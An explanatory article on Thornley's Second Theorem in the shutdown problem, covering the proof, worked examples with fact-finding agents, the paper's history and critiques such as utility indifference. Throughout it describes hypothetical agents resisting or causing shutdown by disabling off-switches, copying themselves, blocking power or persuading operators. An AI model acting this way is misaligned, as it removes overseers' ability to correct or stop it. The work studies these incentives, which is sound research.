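# Thornley's Second Theorem on the Shutdown Problem

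## What the theorem says and how it is proved

The shutdown problem is to design an artificial agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong introduced it in their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley treated it as a question for decision theory, listing conditions on an agent's preferences and proving three theorems about what follows from them. The Second Theorem, which has the shortest proof, concerns ties, where an agent has no preference between two prospects. If the agent's preferences meet three conditions, even the slightest improvement or worsening of either prospect breaks the tie. Thornley argues that a useful agent must rank a great many outcomes,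 so exact ties between an early shutdown and a late one will be rare, and that an agent without such a tie will often try to influence its button.

Some agents don't raise this problem. Thornley's example is MuZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, which does not know that people can shut it down and could not stop them if it did. Its goals therefore don't affect whether it shuts down. A more powerful agent's goals could, because it might disable its off-switch, copy itself to other servers, block access to its power source, or persuade its operators not to press the button. Nobody knows how to reliably build an agent that always does what people want, including shutting down. The button is meant as insurance in case that attempt fails, so it has to stay operational and under human control. Thornley also requires that the agent be useful, because if the only agents that respect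 the button are useless, developers may build useful ones that don't.

Thornley's theorems deal only with the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues used "corrigibility" for a broader requirement, that an agent also repair its button, let people modify the agent itself, and preserve these behaviors when it rewrites itself or builds other agents.

### Trajectories, lotteries and preferences

The formal setting resembles the Markov decision processes of reinforcement learning. At each timestep, the environment is in some state and the agent picks an action. The state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. A trajectory is one possible sequence of states and actions over the agent's whole life. The model has no reward function because Thornley is describing an agent whose training has ended.

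A lottery is a probability distribution over trajectories. The probabilities come from the agent's beliefs about which trajectories each action might lead to, not from the objective facts. A single trajectory counts as a lottery that yields it with probability 1, so anything proved for all lotteries also holds for all trajectories.

Preferences run over lotteries. Thornley takes weak preference ("at least as good as", from the agent's point of view) as the primitive notion and defines three further relations from it:

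- The agent strictly prefers X to Y if it weakly prefers X to Y and does not weakly prefer Y to X.
- It is indifferent between X and Y if it weakly prefers each to the other.
- It has a preferential gap between X and Y if it weakly prefers neither to the other.

"Prefers", without a qualifier, means strictly prefers. An agent that lacks a preference between X and Y is therefore either indifferent or has a preferential gap, and most of what follows depends on this distinction. If the agent is indifferent, any improvement or worsening of either option would create a preference, whereas if it has a preferential gap, at least some would not. Thornley gave an everyday example of each in an undated lecture, *MLAB Talk on the Shutdown Problem*. Someone offered two identical envelopes, each containing three dollar bills, is indifferent, because adding a fourth bill to either would make them prefer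 that one. Someone choosing between a career as an accountant and a career in the circus probably has a preferential gap. At some pair of salaries they have no preference, and they would still have none if one offer rose by a dollar.

Saying that an agent "knows" or "wants" something is shorthand, since the model requires only that the agent behave as if it had beliefs and preferences, as a chess program behaves as if it valued rooks above knights. The assumption linking preferences to behaviour is that the agent never takes an action when it strictly prefers another available one. This assumption doesn't specify what the agent does when it lacks a preference.

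### The First Theorem

The First Theorem applies in what Thornley calls a shutdown-influencing state. The agent there has three possible actions. It can leave the button alone (Leave), try to prevent its pressing (Prevent) or try to cause it (Cause). Write g for the probability of a press under Leave. Prevent lowers that probability to f, Cause raises it to h, and the choice changes nothing else. If someone presses the button the agent shuts down at once, and if nobody does it carries on. The theorem has six conditions:

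- Option Set Independence: the preference between two lotteries does not depend on which other lotteries are available.
- Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next timestep and evaluates its present actions accordingly.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in which of the three actions it took in shutdown-influencing states.
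- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: moving probability between parts of a lottery that the agent is indifferent between leaves it indifferent to the change.
- Transitivity: if the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z.
- Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a gamble between them with a higher chance of X to one with a lower chance of X.

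An agent that meets all six conditions will reliably choose Prevent if it prefers the outcome it predicts when the button stays unpressed to the outcome it predicts when someone presses the button. It will reliably choose Cause if it has the opposite preference.

The proof treats the three actions as gambles on the same two outcomes, pressed and unpressed, with different probabilities. The two indifference conditions ensure that the outcomes count as the same whichever action led to them. By Better Chances, the agent then prefers the action most likely to lead to the outcome it favours. Since it never takes an action it ranks below another, it takes that one.

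So an agent that prefers either the pressed or the unpressed outcome will try to influence the button. The First Theorem doesn't establish whether an agent will have such a preference, and neither of its clauses applies to an agent without one.

### The Second Theorem

Two of the three conditions, Option Set Independence and Transitivity, carry over from the First Theorem. The new condition, Completeness, requires that for any two lotteries, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other, which means the agent has no preferential gaps.

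Now take any agent that satisfies the three conditions, and any lotteries X and Y between which it lacks a preference. Write X+ for any lottery the agent prefers to X, and X− for any lottery to which it prefers X. Define Y+ and Y− in the same way. Thornley's theorem has four clauses:

1. The agent prefers X+ to Y.
2. The agent prefers Y to X−.
3. The agent prefers Y+ to X.
4. The agent prefers X to Y−.

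The plus and minus signs show only how the agent ranks the lotteries. X+ can be any lottery that the agent prefers to X, not just a modified version of X.

The proof needs two facts about transitive preferences, which Thornley takes from the economist Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*. By PI-Transitivity (P for preference, I for indifference), an agent that prefers A to B and is indifferent between B and C prefers A to C. Such an agent weakly prefers A to B and B to C, so by Transitivity it weakly prefers A to C. If it also weakly preferred C to A, then, since it weakly prefers B to C, it would weakly prefer B to A, which contradicts its strict preference for A over B. So it strictly prefers A to C. By IP-Transitivity, an agent that is indifferent between A and B and prefers B to C prefers A to C. The same argument proves this.

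With these in hand the proof takes a few lines:

1. By Option Set Independence, the agent's preference between two lotteries is the same whatever else is on offer, so it makes sense to speak of "the" preference between them.
2. The agent lacks a preference between X and Y, which leaves indifference or a preferential gap. Completeness rules out the gap, so the agent is indifferent.
3. The agent prefers X+ to X and is indifferent between X and Y, so by PI-Transitivity it prefers X+ to Y. Swapping the roles of X and Y, it prefers Y+ to X.
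4. The agent is indifferent between Y and X and prefers X to X−, so by IP-Transitivity it prefers Y to X−. Swapping again, it prefers X to Y−.

The result requires both Completeness and Transitivity. The person choosing between accountancy and the circus has incomplete preferences, and still lacks a preference between the two when one comes with an extra dollar. An agent that prefers more money to less only when the difference is at least two dollars, and is otherwise indifferent, has complete preferences that violate Transitivity. It is indifferent between $100 and $101 and prefers $102 to $100, but it is still indifferent between $102 and $101.

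Option Set Independence has a smaller role, which is to extend the conclusion from one decision to others with different menus of options. If the menu is held fixed, steps 2 to 4 work without this condition, provided the agent's preferences given that menu are complete and transitive.

The lecture *MLAB Talk on the Shutdown Problem* uses a smaller version of the argument to show how it bears on shutdown. There is one short trajectory, in which the button is pressed early, and two long ones, in which it is pressed late. The agent prefers the second long trajectory to the first, as any agent with a goal will for some such pair. If it lacks a preference between the short trajectory and the first long one, it must prefer the second long one to the short one, and so has a reason to prevent an early press. If it instead lacks a preference between the short trajectory and the second long one, it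 must prefer the short one to the first long one, and so has a reason to cause an early press. It can therefore lack a preference between the short trajectory and at most one of the long ones. Thornley's paper extends this to a larger example, an imagined agent whose job is to discover facts.

### A theorem with no button in it

The Second Theorem's assumptions are not weaker than the First Theorem's, though the numbering and Thornley's stress on generality may suggest otherwise. The two sets of conditions overlap, but neither contains the other. All three of Thornley's theorems do cover a wider class of agents than the theorems of Soares and colleagues, which apply to agents representable as maximisers of expected utility. The Second Theorem, for example, needs none of the further axioms about probability on which expected utility theory rests.

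| Condition | First Theorem | Second Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | required | required |
| Transitivity | required | required |
| Backward Induction | required | |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | required | |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | required | |
| Better Chances | required | |
| Completeness | | required |

The conclusions also differ in kind. The Second Theorem's conclusion is about the shape of a ranking, and the theorem's statement does not mention a button, shutdown or any action. The proof never uses the fact that X and Y are lotteries, so it would work equally well for objects of any other kind.

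An agent that prefers the button unpressed need not try to prevent a press. One example is an agent that follows maximin, which ranks every lottery by its worst possible trajectory. Its preferences are complete, transitive and independent of the option set, so the Second Theorem applies. In a shutdown-influencing state where the worst possible trajectory after a press is worse than the worst without one, the agent prefers the button unpressed. Suppose that Leave carries a 50% chance of a press and Prevent a 10% chance. Both have the same worst case, so the agent is indifferent between them, and nothing in the theorems implies that it will try to prevent a press. The First Theorem does not apply because it requires Better Chances, which this agent violates.

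An agent with preferential gaps can satisfy the conditions of the First Theorem but not those of the Second. The First Theorem does not require completeness, and the proof in Thornley's appendix explicitly allows for gaps between the pressed and unpressed outcomes. If such an agent meets the six conditions, it will act on any preference it does have about the button.

The claim that useful agents will often interfere with their buttons therefore needs both theorems, with seven conditions in all. It also needs the premise that useful agents have many preferences of the relevant sort, which neither theorem establishes. Thornley (2025) later summarized the argument by saying that, under innocuous-seeming conditions, agents "will rarely lack a preference about when they're shut down". That summary is fair, but "rarely" depends on the premise about useful agents, since the Second Theorem gives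 only the rule for breaking ties.

### From contest entry to journal article

Thornley's work on the problem first appeared as an entry to the AI Alignment Awards, a research contest. Akash (2023) announced the results on 13 July 2023 in *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*. Thornley's entry won $16,000, the largest prize given. It had two theorems, which Thornley said show that the shutdown problem is hard even for agents that meet weaker conditions than expected utility maximisers do. *Only a hack can solve the shutdown problem*, a forum post by another entrant, lists the entry's full title in its bibliography as "The shutdown problem: Two theorems, incomplete preferences as a solution".

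Later in 2023, Thornley posted a revised version of the entry's first half on the forum LessWrong as *The Shutdown Problem: Three Theorems*. Thornley submitted the paper as a preprint on 7 March 2024. *Philosophical Studies* accepted it on 8 April, and Thornley revised the preprint the next day, by which time it had its present subtitle, "An AI Engineering Puzzle for Decision Theorists". The journal published the paper online on 19 June, in a volume dated 2025.

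The entry's second theorem was probably not the same as today's. In the lecture *MLAB Talk on the Shutdown Problem*, Thornley used the name "My Second Theorem" for the result that useful agents will often incur significant costs to manipulate the button, which is now the Third Theorem. He also gave the argument about one short and two long trajectories in the lecture, but not under that name. In a comment on another forum post, *What's hard about the shutdown problem*, he located the Second Theorem, in its present sense, in "my updated version of the shutdown problem paper". Most likely, the result about ties became a numbered theorem during the revision, and the result about costs was renumbered as the third.

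However, Thornley summarized the entry's two theorems as together implying that the more useful an agent is, the more states there are in which it tries to prevent or cause a press. That sounds closer to the result about ties than to the one about costs, so some form of the idea was probably there from the start. The entry's conditions also had different names. *Only a hack can solve the shutdown problem* mentions a property called "indifferent to contractions", but the journal article has no condition of that name. A 2023 citation of "Thornley's Second Theorem" may well refer to a different result.

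In the abstract of the revised preprint, Thornley wrote that the theorems "show" that agents meeting the conditions will often try to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button. The journal's abstract has "suggest" instead, a more important change than the new title. "Suggest" is the right word, because how often agents would do this depends heavily on the premise about useful agents.

### An elementary result

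A commenter on the LessWrong draft, *The Shutdown Problem: Three Theorems*, found the theorems underwhelming and called the Second Theorem "a pretty well known result, and pretty easy". If an agent's preferences are complete and transitive, all the lotteries can be sorted into classes, with two lotteries in the same class when the agent is indifferent between them, and the classes can be ranked in a single order from worst to best. X and Y are in the same class, so any lottery ranked above X is also ranked above Y, and any lottery ranked below one is ranked below the other. This is the whole theorem, and the commenter thought that Thornley's division of Transitivity into named sub-principles made it harder to see.

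The objection is mathematically correct. Thornley's proof takes its key step from Sen's book, and the rest fits in a paragraph. The proof can be even shorter under the definition in Thornley's lecture, where indifference is a lack of preference that every improvement or worsening breaks. On that definition, the four clauses follow from Completeness alone, without Transitivity. The journal article defines indifference through weak preference, so Thornley has to prove there that indifference is sensitive to improvements.

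Thornley did not dispute the point about difficulty, but replied that slow, detailed theorems help the search for solutions because each condition is a place where an agent might be built differently. Thornley added that "thinking about Theorems 2 and 3-ish stuff" had first given him the idea that incomplete preferences might help. The commenter accepted that the theorem had "done its job" if it had led Thornley to that idea.

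The shorter proof makes the role of Completeness harder to see than Thornley's longer proof does. Sorting lotteries into classes works only if ties are transitive, so that two things tied with a third are tied with each other. Indifference is transitive when preferences are, but preferential gaps need not be. An agent with gaps can lack a preference between a short trajectory and each of two long ones while preferring one of the long ones to the other, and then no class can hold all three. Thornley's proof rules out this case in a single explicit step, which uses Completeness to infer indifference from a lack of preference.

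## The case that useful agents will care about being shut down

Thornley's argument starts with an example of a useful agent, one whose job is to discover facts. Nobody could rely on it for that job unless, among lives of equal length, it mostly preferred those in which it finds more facts, because otherwise it would have no reason to choose the more productive course. This premise doesn't involve shutdown, since it compares only lives of the same length. The Second Theorem connects this premise to shutdown by deriving preferences between short and long lives from preferences among lives of equal length.

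### Thirty-six pairs

Suppose the agent can have a short life or a long one, and can find from 0 to 5 facts in either. It ranks the six short trajectories by the number of facts found, and ranks the six long ones the same way. There are 36 ways to pair a short trajectory with a long one.

Now suppose the agent lacks a preference between the short life with 3 facts and the long life with 2. It prefers the long lives with 3, 4 or 5 facts to the long life with 2, so by the Second Theorem it also prefers them to the short life with 3. By the same theorem, it prefers the short life with 3 facts to the long lives with 0 or 1. The agent therefore lacks a preference between the short life with 3 facts and only one long life. The same reasoning applies to every short life, so the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs and must have one in at least 30.

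An agent can have at most six ties, and one that preferred every long life to every short one would have none. The agent in the table has six because it values only the number of facts. Each cell gives the life it prefers.

| | Long, 0 facts | Long, 1 | Long, 2 | Long, 3 | Long, 4 | Long, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, 0 facts | tie | long | long | long | long | long |
| Short, 1 | short | tie | long | long | long | long |
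| Short, 2 | short | short | tie | long | long | long |
| Short, 3 | short | short | short | tie | long | long |
| Short, 4 | short | short | short | short | tie | long |
| Short, 5 | short | short | short | short | short | tie |

This agent is indifferent in 6 pairs, prefers the long life in 15, and prefers the short life in 15. It attaches no value to survival as such, and all its preferences between short and long lives come from its interest in facts.

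More generally, m ranks of short life and n ranks of long life form mn pairs. No rank ties with more than one rank of the other kind, so the agent can lack a preference in at most min(m, n) pairs. With 6 short ranks and 20 long ones, for example, that is at most 6 of 120 pairs.

Thornley concedes that the example is "unduly precise", since a useful agent only needs to generally prefer more facts to fewer. Small exceptions make little difference. For example, if the agent did not distinguish 4 facts from 5, it could lack a preference in up to 8 of the 36 pairs instead of 6.

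### From a preference to the button

The First Theorem connects these preferences with action. Suppose the fact-counting agent reaches a shutdown-influencing state after finding 2 facts. If someone presses the button, its life ends there. If nobody does, it expects to find 3 more, making 5. It prefers the long life with 5 facts to the short one with 2, and its three actions give it these chances of each:

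| Action | Short life, 2 facts | Long life, 5 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 10% | 90% |
| Leave | 50% | 50% |
| Cause | 90% | 10% |

The agent prefers a higher chance of the outcome it favours, so it ranks Prevent above Leave and Leave above Cause, and tries to prevent the press. It would do the same if Prevent lowered the chance of a press only from 50% to 49%, or if the agent expected to find just one more fact.

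This agent would never choose Cause to get a better outcome, because the facts it has already found count whether or not it is shut down, and running longer can only add to them. An agent has that reason to choose Cause only if staying on can set back its goal. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, describes an agent that wants as much money as possible in its user's bank account. Suppose the agent's running costs come out of that account and exceed anything it can earn. The balance will be $400 if someone shuts the agent down now and $100 if it carries on. With the same probabilities as before, the agent picks Cause. This could be harmful because, as Thornley points out, one way to get people to press the button is to behave in ways they won't like.

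The combined argument needs seven conditions. Completeness, Transitivity and Option Set Independence make ties between short and long lives rare. Backward Induction, Better Chances, Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, and Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries then take the argument from the remaining preferences to a choice of Prevent or Cause.

### Discrimination and the knife edge

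The more finely an agent distinguishes between outcomes, the more often it will have some preference about its button. If it has the same number of ranks for short and long lives, it can lack a preference in at most half the short-long pairs with two ranks of each, a sixth with six, and 1% with a hundred. Thornley calls this a trade-off between discrimination and shutdownability. Developers could allow the agent to lack a preference more often by building it to ignore differences between outcomes, but its job requires it to notice many of those differences.

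However, making an agent less discriminating would not be enough to make it safe. Removing the fine distinctions that rule out ties makes ties possible but does not guarantee them. An agent could have no preferences among short lives and none among long lives, yet still prefer any long life to any short one. Such an agent would be useless and would also resist shutdown.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley describes the exact tie that developers would need as a "knife edge". If the long life gets slightly better or the short one slightly worse, the agent may resist shutdown. If the change goes the other way, it may seek shutdown. Even with an exact tie, the two theorems do not guarantee that the agent leaves the button alone, since an agent that is indifferent between Leave, Prevent and Cause might do any of them. If influencing the button had a small downside for the agent,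 it would normally choose Leave.

### The earlier result for expected utility maximisers

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues had already found a version of this balancing problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). Their agents maximise expected utility, meaning they assign a number to each outcome and choose the action with the highest probability-weighted average. In the model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. If the programmers don't press the button, the agent gets whatever utility its ordinary goal yields. If they do, it gets a fixed reward for shutting down, and the programmers choose the size of that reward.

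The paper has one theorem for when the reward for shutting down is too low and another for when it is too high. For any action that sets back the agent's ordinary goal but makes a press of the shutdown button less likely, there is a threshold below which the agent prefers that action to leaving the button alone. Likewise, for any action that sets back that goal but makes a press more likely, there is a threshold above which the agent prefers that action to leaving the button alone.

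An example with invented numbers shows how narrow the safe range can be. Suppose the ordinary goal yields 10 if nobody presses the button, and the chance of a press is 50%. By accepting a yield of 9 instead, the agent can change that chance to 10% or to 90%. Leaving the button alone is worth 5 plus half the reward, while preventing a press is worth 8.1 plus a tenth of the reward, so prevention is better whenever the reward is below 7.75. By a similar calculation, causing a press is better whenever the reward is above 10.25. Between those values, the agent leaves the button alone.

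If influencing the button lowers the agent's utility by only 0.1, the safe range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025. If it doesn't lower the agent's utility at all, only a reward of exactly 10 is safe. Soares and colleagues note in a footnote that the less utility the agent loses through manipulation, the closer the reward must be to the value available when nobody presses the button.

Thornley's assumptions are weaker because they don't require the agent to weigh numerical values by probabilities, as an expected utility maximiser does. The First Theorem also has a stronger conclusion, since it establishes what the agent will do as well as what it has an incentive to do.

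In another respect, though, the First Theorem assumes more than the 2015 theorems do. It applies only where the agent loses nothing by influencing the button and does not mind having tried. The 2015 theorems allow for a loss, which could include a penalty for interfering with the button. An expected utility maximiser with such a penalty violates one of Thornley's conditions but still falls under the 2015 theorems.

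### When influencing the button has a cost

Real attempts to influence a button would take time, energy and computing power that the agent could otherwise use to pursue its goal. The Third Theorem allows for this. It keeps Completeness, Transitivity and Option Set Independence, and adds Pareto Indifference, under which the agent is indifferent between two trajectories if the button is pressed at the same time in both and the agent achieves its goal to the same extent at every timestep.

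The theorem is about patience, a willingness to give up some progress now for more later. In any situation where an agent is patient, it will also accept an early loss either to avoid a later shutdown or to cause one. The more patient it is, the larger the loss it will accept.

In Thornley's example, the agent would rather find 101 facts at the second timestep than 50 at the first. This takes little patience, since even an agent that valued a later fact half as much as a present one would make the same choice. Suppose also that, after finding 50 facts, the agent doesn't care whether it shuts down at once or runs for one more timestep and finds nothing. It then prefers finding no facts now and 101 later to finding 50 now and shutting down. To prevent the shutdown, it would give up all the resources it could have used to find those 50 facts. Because an impatient agent is also less useful, Thornley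 concludes that there is a second trade-off, between patience and shutdownability.

The example compares certain shutdown with certain survival, and the agent's choice can change when neither is certain. Suppose that if the agent leaves the button alone, it finds 50 facts now and has a 50% chance of surviving to find 101 more. If it prevents a press, it finds no facts now and has a 90% chance of surviving to find 101. Even a perfectly patient agent that maximised the expected number of facts would leave the button alone, since it would find 100.5 facts on average that way and only 90.9 by preventing a press. The Third Theorem shows that such an agent will give up something to influence shutdown in some cases. How much it would give up depends on how likely a press is and how much the agent can change that probability.

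### From pairs of trajectories to real situations

Thornley infers from the count of pairs that trying to prevent or cause a press "will often be a way of shifting probability mass" towards a trajectory the agent prefers. This does not follow from the count alone, because 30 out of 36 is a proportion of possible comparisons, and the agent may meet some of these far more often than others.

It is also a count of ranks, and many possible lives can share a rank. Suppose there are 100 possible short lives and 100 possible long ones, and 95 of each yield no facts. An agent that values only facts is then indifferent between the short life and the long one in more than 9,000 of the 10,000 pairs, although it still distinguishes between any two different numbers of facts.

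*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues about what most variants of an agent's value function would favour. It argues that such results reveal little about how a particular agent will behave. Thornley's count covers the preferences of a single agent, so it avoids part of this objection, but it also leaves open which comparisons will matter in practice.

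The First Theorem requires a preference between the lottery the agent predicts if someone presses the button and the one it predicts if nobody does. Both lotteries have the same past, so the fact-counting agent can face only the 21 pairs in which the long life contains at least as many facts as the short one, and 6 of those are ties. If the agent is certain there is nothing left to find, it has no preference about the button, even though it meets all seven conditions. An agent could meet every condition and still be indifferent in every shutdown-influencing state it reaches. Strictly speaking, it is therefore too strong to claim, as Thornley does, that to be sure an agent won't manipulate its button, one must be sure that it violates at least one condition.

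The gap closes if we add the premise that, in most of the shutdown-influencing states it meets, the agent expects carrying on to serve its goal either better or worse than stopping would. This premise is very plausible for a goal that accumulates, such as finding facts. Even a 1% chance of one more fact is enough. The agent is indifferent between stopping now and carrying on to find nothing. It prefers carrying on with some chance of a new fact to carrying on with none, so it also prefers carrying on with that chance to stopping. For a limited task, the premise may fail once the work is finished, but it holds while the work is under way, which is when operators are likely to need the button most.

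For agents like these, the conclusion hardly depends on counting pairs. Thornley quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The Second Theorem matters more when developers try to remove the incentive to avoid shutdown by making shutdown exactly as attractive as carrying on. If the agent's ranking of shutdown stays fixed, shutdown can tie with only one rank of prospects, and the agent's prospects will change as it works. Soares and colleagues give the example of an initially indifferent agent that wins the lottery and so has a reason to prevent its shutdown. An agent whose prospects worsened would have a reason to cause its own shutdown.

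Whether "often" is accurate also depends on how frequently agents get the chance to influence their buttons, which none of the theorems covers. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a request to shut down may itself change the agent's predictions, because the request is evidence that carrying on would turn out badly.

In a forum post proposing incomplete preferences as a solution, Thornley claims more cautiously that an agent preferring some long lives to some short ones, or some short lives to some long ones, "plausibly" has incentives "sometimes" to shift the chances between an early shutdown and a late one. "Sometimes" needs much less support than "often", since it requires only some situations in which the agent's prospects differ from what shutdown offers. The weaker claim is still concerning, because an agent that disables its button once may leave nobody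 able to shut it down later.

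## Whether the assumptions fit real agents

Critics of Thornley's argument generally accept that the theorems are valid. They object that the agents people are likely to build will not meet the conditions, or will meet them without being dangerous. The objections concern Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation and Option Set Independence. Recent experiments on language models bear on Transitivity and, less directly, on Completeness.

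### What a shutdown request changes

Thorstad attacks the First Theorem. Without that theorem, the preferences that the Second Theorem derives need not lead to any action. Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem is narrower than Thornley's, since it covers only situations where the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. It also lets the agent encourage its own shutdown, which would be desirable in those situations.

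Thorstad's example is a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog prefers eating it to dropping it, but prefers dropping it once told to. The first preference is unconditional and the second is conditional on the request. Thorstad argues that the First Theorem describes only unconditional preferences, because nobody has asked the agent in a shutdown-influencing state to do anything. He therefore adds an earlier step in which a human may ask the agent to shut down. The agent revises its beliefs in light of the request and then chooses between Leave, Prevent and Cause.

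A shutdown request is evidence that carrying on could end badly. Suppose an agent values shutting down at 0, carrying on normally at 10, and a catastrophe at −1,000. If it thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%, carrying on is worth about 9. If the request raises that chance to 2%, carrying on is worth about −10, and the agent prefers to shut down. Such an agent can meet all six conditions of the First Theorem, and the theorem then implies that the agent will choose Cause. That counts as a failure under Thornley's definition of the problem but not under Thorstad's, and it is not very worrying when the operators have just asked for a shutdown.

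However, this works only for an agent that already regards the catastrophe as bad. An agent that values only finding facts learns from the request that its operators object to something. Unless this changes how many facts it expects to find, it will still prefer to carry on.

Thorstad's other point holds whatever the agent predicts. Once trajectories include requests, there can be two trajectories in which people ask the agent to shut down that differ only in whether it tries to prevent the button press. An agent that cares about human preferences will prefer the trajectory in which it doesn't try. This violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, so the First Theorem does not apply.

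Thorstad says that excluding such agents requires assuming that agents will be badly confused about human preferences, or largely unconcerned with them, even when people state those preferences emphatically. He adds that an agent can sometimes fail to do what people want and still stop when warned of a catastrophe.

### Training an aversion to manipulation

Thornley considered agents that dislike manipulating their shutdown buttons, but doubted that training could reliably produce them. Suppose developers put an agent in an environment where it can block someone's access to the button, and give it less reward when it does. When the agent eventually stops, it may have learned to leave the button under human control, or only to avoid that way of blocking it. If it learned only the latter, it might still get another agent to block the button, or build a decoy. Developers could train against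 each of these behaviors, but they would not know whether the agent had acquired a general aversion or a list of specific ones.

The aversion could also be too weak. In the earlier example, Prevent cuts the chance of a press by 40 percentage points, so the fact-counting agent finds 1.2 more facts on average. If the agent maximises the expected number of facts, an aversion equivalent to losing 2 facts is enough to stop it from choosing Prevent. But if the agent later expects to find 50 more facts, Prevent is worth 20 facts on average, and the same aversion is no longer enough. An aversion that stops the agent throughout training can therefore fail when the agent has much more to gain.

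Soares and colleagues had a similar objection to explicit penalties for deception and manipulation, because an agent with such penalties still has a reason to look for ways of influencing people that the definition of "manipulation" misses. They considered this search dangerous even if the programmers expect it to fail, and wanted agents with no incentive to begin it.

Thorstad replies that developers need to train this specific aversion only if their agents are otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and resist requests to stop. This is a fair criticism of the prediction that useful agents will often manipulate their buttons, because that prediction depends on an assumption about how little regard for human wishes agents will get from ordinary training. It is less effective against Thornley's argument for seeking another solution, because the button is there in case other training fails,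 and its designers can't assume that this training has worked.

None of this affects the Second Theorem. Thorstad declines to challenge Transitivity or Option Set Independence, and he raises no objection to Completeness. (The "Theorem 2" in his paper is a different result, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, about the reward functions an agent might learn in training.) An agent that respects shutdown requests can have complete and transitive preferences. The Second Theorem then implies that obeying a request after finding 2 facts can tie with disobeying it and finding n facts for at most one value of n. If the agent weighs obedience against facts, it will disobey for any larger n. The exception, which the theorem also allows, is an agent that prefers obedience however many facts are at stake.

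### Following instructions

A commenter on Thornley's LessWrong draft suggested avoiding the problem by making agents whose main goal is to follow instructions, so that an instruction to shut down would not conflict with that goal. The commenter thought this goal much easier to specify than the good of humanity, since language models already understand instructions fairly well. The commenter also proposed that the agent describe its plans and ask for approval before doing anything with a large impact.

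Thornley agreed that developers will probably train the first highly capable general systems to follow instructions, and that success would solve the shutdown problem. But he said the hard part is making sure the agent's ultimate goal is to follow instructions, which is different from understanding them. The commenter agreed that this was difficult, but pointed out that an agent with a slightly wrong version of the goal might still shut down when asked, if people noticed the error in time.

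Whether the two theorems apply to an agent depends heavily on its exact goal. An agent that wants to complete the instructions it already has may prefer that no one tell it to stop. It would then obey any shutdown instruction it received but try to prevent people from giving one, and the theorems would apply to it as they do to the fact-counting agent. To avoid this, developers would need to give the agent a goal that also favours leaving people free to change their instructions.

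### Utility indifference and the option set

An older proposal raises the question of Option Set Independence. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI whose overseer can blow it up at the first sign of misbehaviour, which gives the AI a reason to seize the detonator. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off, while leaving its other motivations unchanged.

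Applied to a shutdown button, the method starts with the agent's original utility function, u. Take all the possible worlds that share a history up to the moment when someone either presses the button or doesn't. Let U₁ be the average utility of the worlds with a press, weighted by their probabilities, and U₀ the average for the worlds without one. In worlds without a press, the new utility function v is the same as u. In worlds with a press,

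v = u − U₁ + U₀.

If the worlds with a press average 2 and the worlds without one average 10, the correction adds 8 to every world with a press, so both groups average 10. Armstrong proved that an agent maximising v makes the same decisions before the event regardless of the event's probability. He recommended using something like a quantum measurement as the event, partly so that its probability stays constant. However, the agent may be able to influence when a human presses a button.

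Thornley thinks this approach shows some promise, but says that such agents violate Option Set Independence. In the comments on the LessWrong draft, he gave an example with three options:

- A: avoid shutdown and get utility 1.
- B: shut down now.
- C: avoid shutdown and get utility 2.

If only A and B are available, the correction makes B worth 1, so the agent is indifferent between them. Adding C makes the corrected value of B 2, which changes the agent's indifference to a preference for B over A.

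A commenter objected that the agent simply maximises expected utility as if it believed that nobody would press the button. That is an odd belief, but it doesn't make preferences depend on the menu. The calculation is short. For a given action, let p be the probability of a press, N the utility the agent expects if there is no press, and S the uncorrected utility it expects if there is one. The correction is N − S, so the action is worth

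(1 − p)N + p(S + N − S) = N.

The probability of a press drops out, and the value of the action does not depend on which other actions are available.

Thornley and the commenter seem to have had different corrections in mind. In Thornley's example, the value of shutdown depends on the best alternative on the menu. The formula on the LessWrong page *utility indifference* similarly takes a maximum over the available actions. The commenter's formula gives each action its own correction. The commenter was less sure about decisions with several steps, where N can depend on what the agent will be able to do later, but noted that treating whole policies as the options avoids this.

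Utility indifference need not violate Option Set Independence. If each action has its own correction, an agent can satisfy all the conditions of both theorems and still have no preference about the button. This is consistent with the Second Theorem, which allows each prospect to tie with one rank of the alternatives. The correction adjusts the value of shutdown so that it always ties with the agent's current prospects.

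One of the proposal's main defects, found by Soares and colleagues, is that an agent of this kind can have an incentive to press its own button when things go badly. Suppose it can take a guaranteed 5 or a gamble with a 10% chance of 10 and a 90% chance of nothing. The gamble is worth only 1 on average. But the agent can first build a mechanical arm that presses the button if it loses. It values this plan at the payoff it expects if the button isn't pressed. Since that happens only when it wins, it values the plan at 10 and prefers it to the guaranteed 5.

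*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) reproduced this in a simulation, where the agent always gambled, however poor the odds. An agent with a different correction still failed when its chance of winning was 50% or more, because it took the gamble and the arm pressed the button whenever the agent lost.

An agent that values its actions as if no press will occur also has no reason to use resources to keep the shutdown mechanism working. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examined a simple version in which the reward for shutting down equals the reward the system would expect on reaching the point where people can shut it down. Setting the reward this way does not necessarily remove the system's incentive to avoid that point or to turn itself into an agent without a button.

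Thornley notes that, in practice, nobody knows how to specify an agent's utility function precisely enough to add the correction. Armstrong thought that people probably couldn't sort possible worlds as the method requires, and that leaving the sorting to the AI could be dangerous.

### What experiments on language models measure

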